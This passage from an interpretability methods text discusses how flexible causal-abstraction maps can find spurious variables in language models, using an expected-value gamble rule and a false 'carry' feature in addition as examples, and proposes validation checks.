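DAS assumes that a variable lies along straight directions in the hidden state. A network might instead store EV along a curve, which DAS could miss. But allowing any map between hidden states and variables makes the test meaningless. Sutter and colleagues proved that, with such freedom, any network can be matched to any procedure under fairly weak assumptions. These include that the network's hidden states keep all the information in its input and that the network does the task correctly.

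They also showed that this happens in practice. Using a flexible map, they reached an IIA of 100% on a language task with models that had random weights. They matched the procedure to small trained models that couldn't do the task, too. A similar search might appear to find the EV rule in a model that has never followed it.

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but draw a different conclusion from it. They are willing to say that the network carries out the procedure in a minimal sense, since researchers can use the map to control its output. But they think a good explanation should also let researchers predict what the network will do on inputs nobody used to build the map. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't guarantee this. So the two groups disagree about what counts as carrying out a procedure, but both can accept tests on new kinds of input. Here, researchers would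 learn the EV direction on single-prize gambles in dollars and test it on two-prize gambles, losses and amounts in other currencies.

Limiting the search to linear maps doesn't remove the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the carried 1 in Llama-3.1-8B's addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, replacing the carry with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. A rotation of the hidden state couldn't make such swaps work consistently, but a slightly more flexible linear map could, even on sums that weren't used to fit it.

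The map had apparently joined two unrelated directions. One separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other changed the answer by 10. When the researchers deleted both directions, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them for addition. The researchers could also link the carry to changes other than 10, which makes little sense if they had found the variable the model uses to add.

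An EV swap could fail in exactly this way. A model may have one direction that separates good gambles from bad ones and another that makes it gamble, with no connection between them. Testing on new gambles of the same kind wouldn't expose the false link, just as new sums didn't expose the false carry. Three further checks would help:

- Delete the supposed EV direction and see whether the instructed model becomes worse at choosing by EV. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so a small drop doesn't prove that the direction is unused.
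- Move the hidden state gradually across the directions the map found and record the choice at each point. If the variable is real, natural states for good gambles should already lie in the region where the model gambles. In the false carry, natural states of both kinds lay in a region where the answer didn't change.
- Swap the same value into prompts with different sure sums. An EV of $50 should lead to the gamble against $40 and to the sure sum against $60. A direction that only pushes the model towards gambling will find it harder to get both right.

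Even a convincing EV variable might not be unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and a procedure under matching interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. Researchers should therefore also search for the rival rules, using the same map and the same number of directions, and repeat every search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the even-chance rule scores as well as the EV rule, or the random copy scores as well as the trained one, the result is better evidence about the search than about the model.

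### When the weights are closed

Outside researchers can run the prompts but not the swaps on a closed commercial model. They can estimate its log-odds from token probabilities, if the company provides them, or from repeated answers. The second method needs many answers, since even 100 answers to one gamble give a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. Researchers may also be unable to run the condition without written reasoning, because some models always reason before they reply.

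These tests can still detect a change of threshold or a rise in b₁, but they can't distinguish a change of weights from a new computation. Running the full experiment on an open model from the same developer would give some evidence, but a smaller model may use cruder shortcuts than a larger one. For a firm answer about a closed model, the company would have to make the swaps itself or give outside researchers access to the hidden states.
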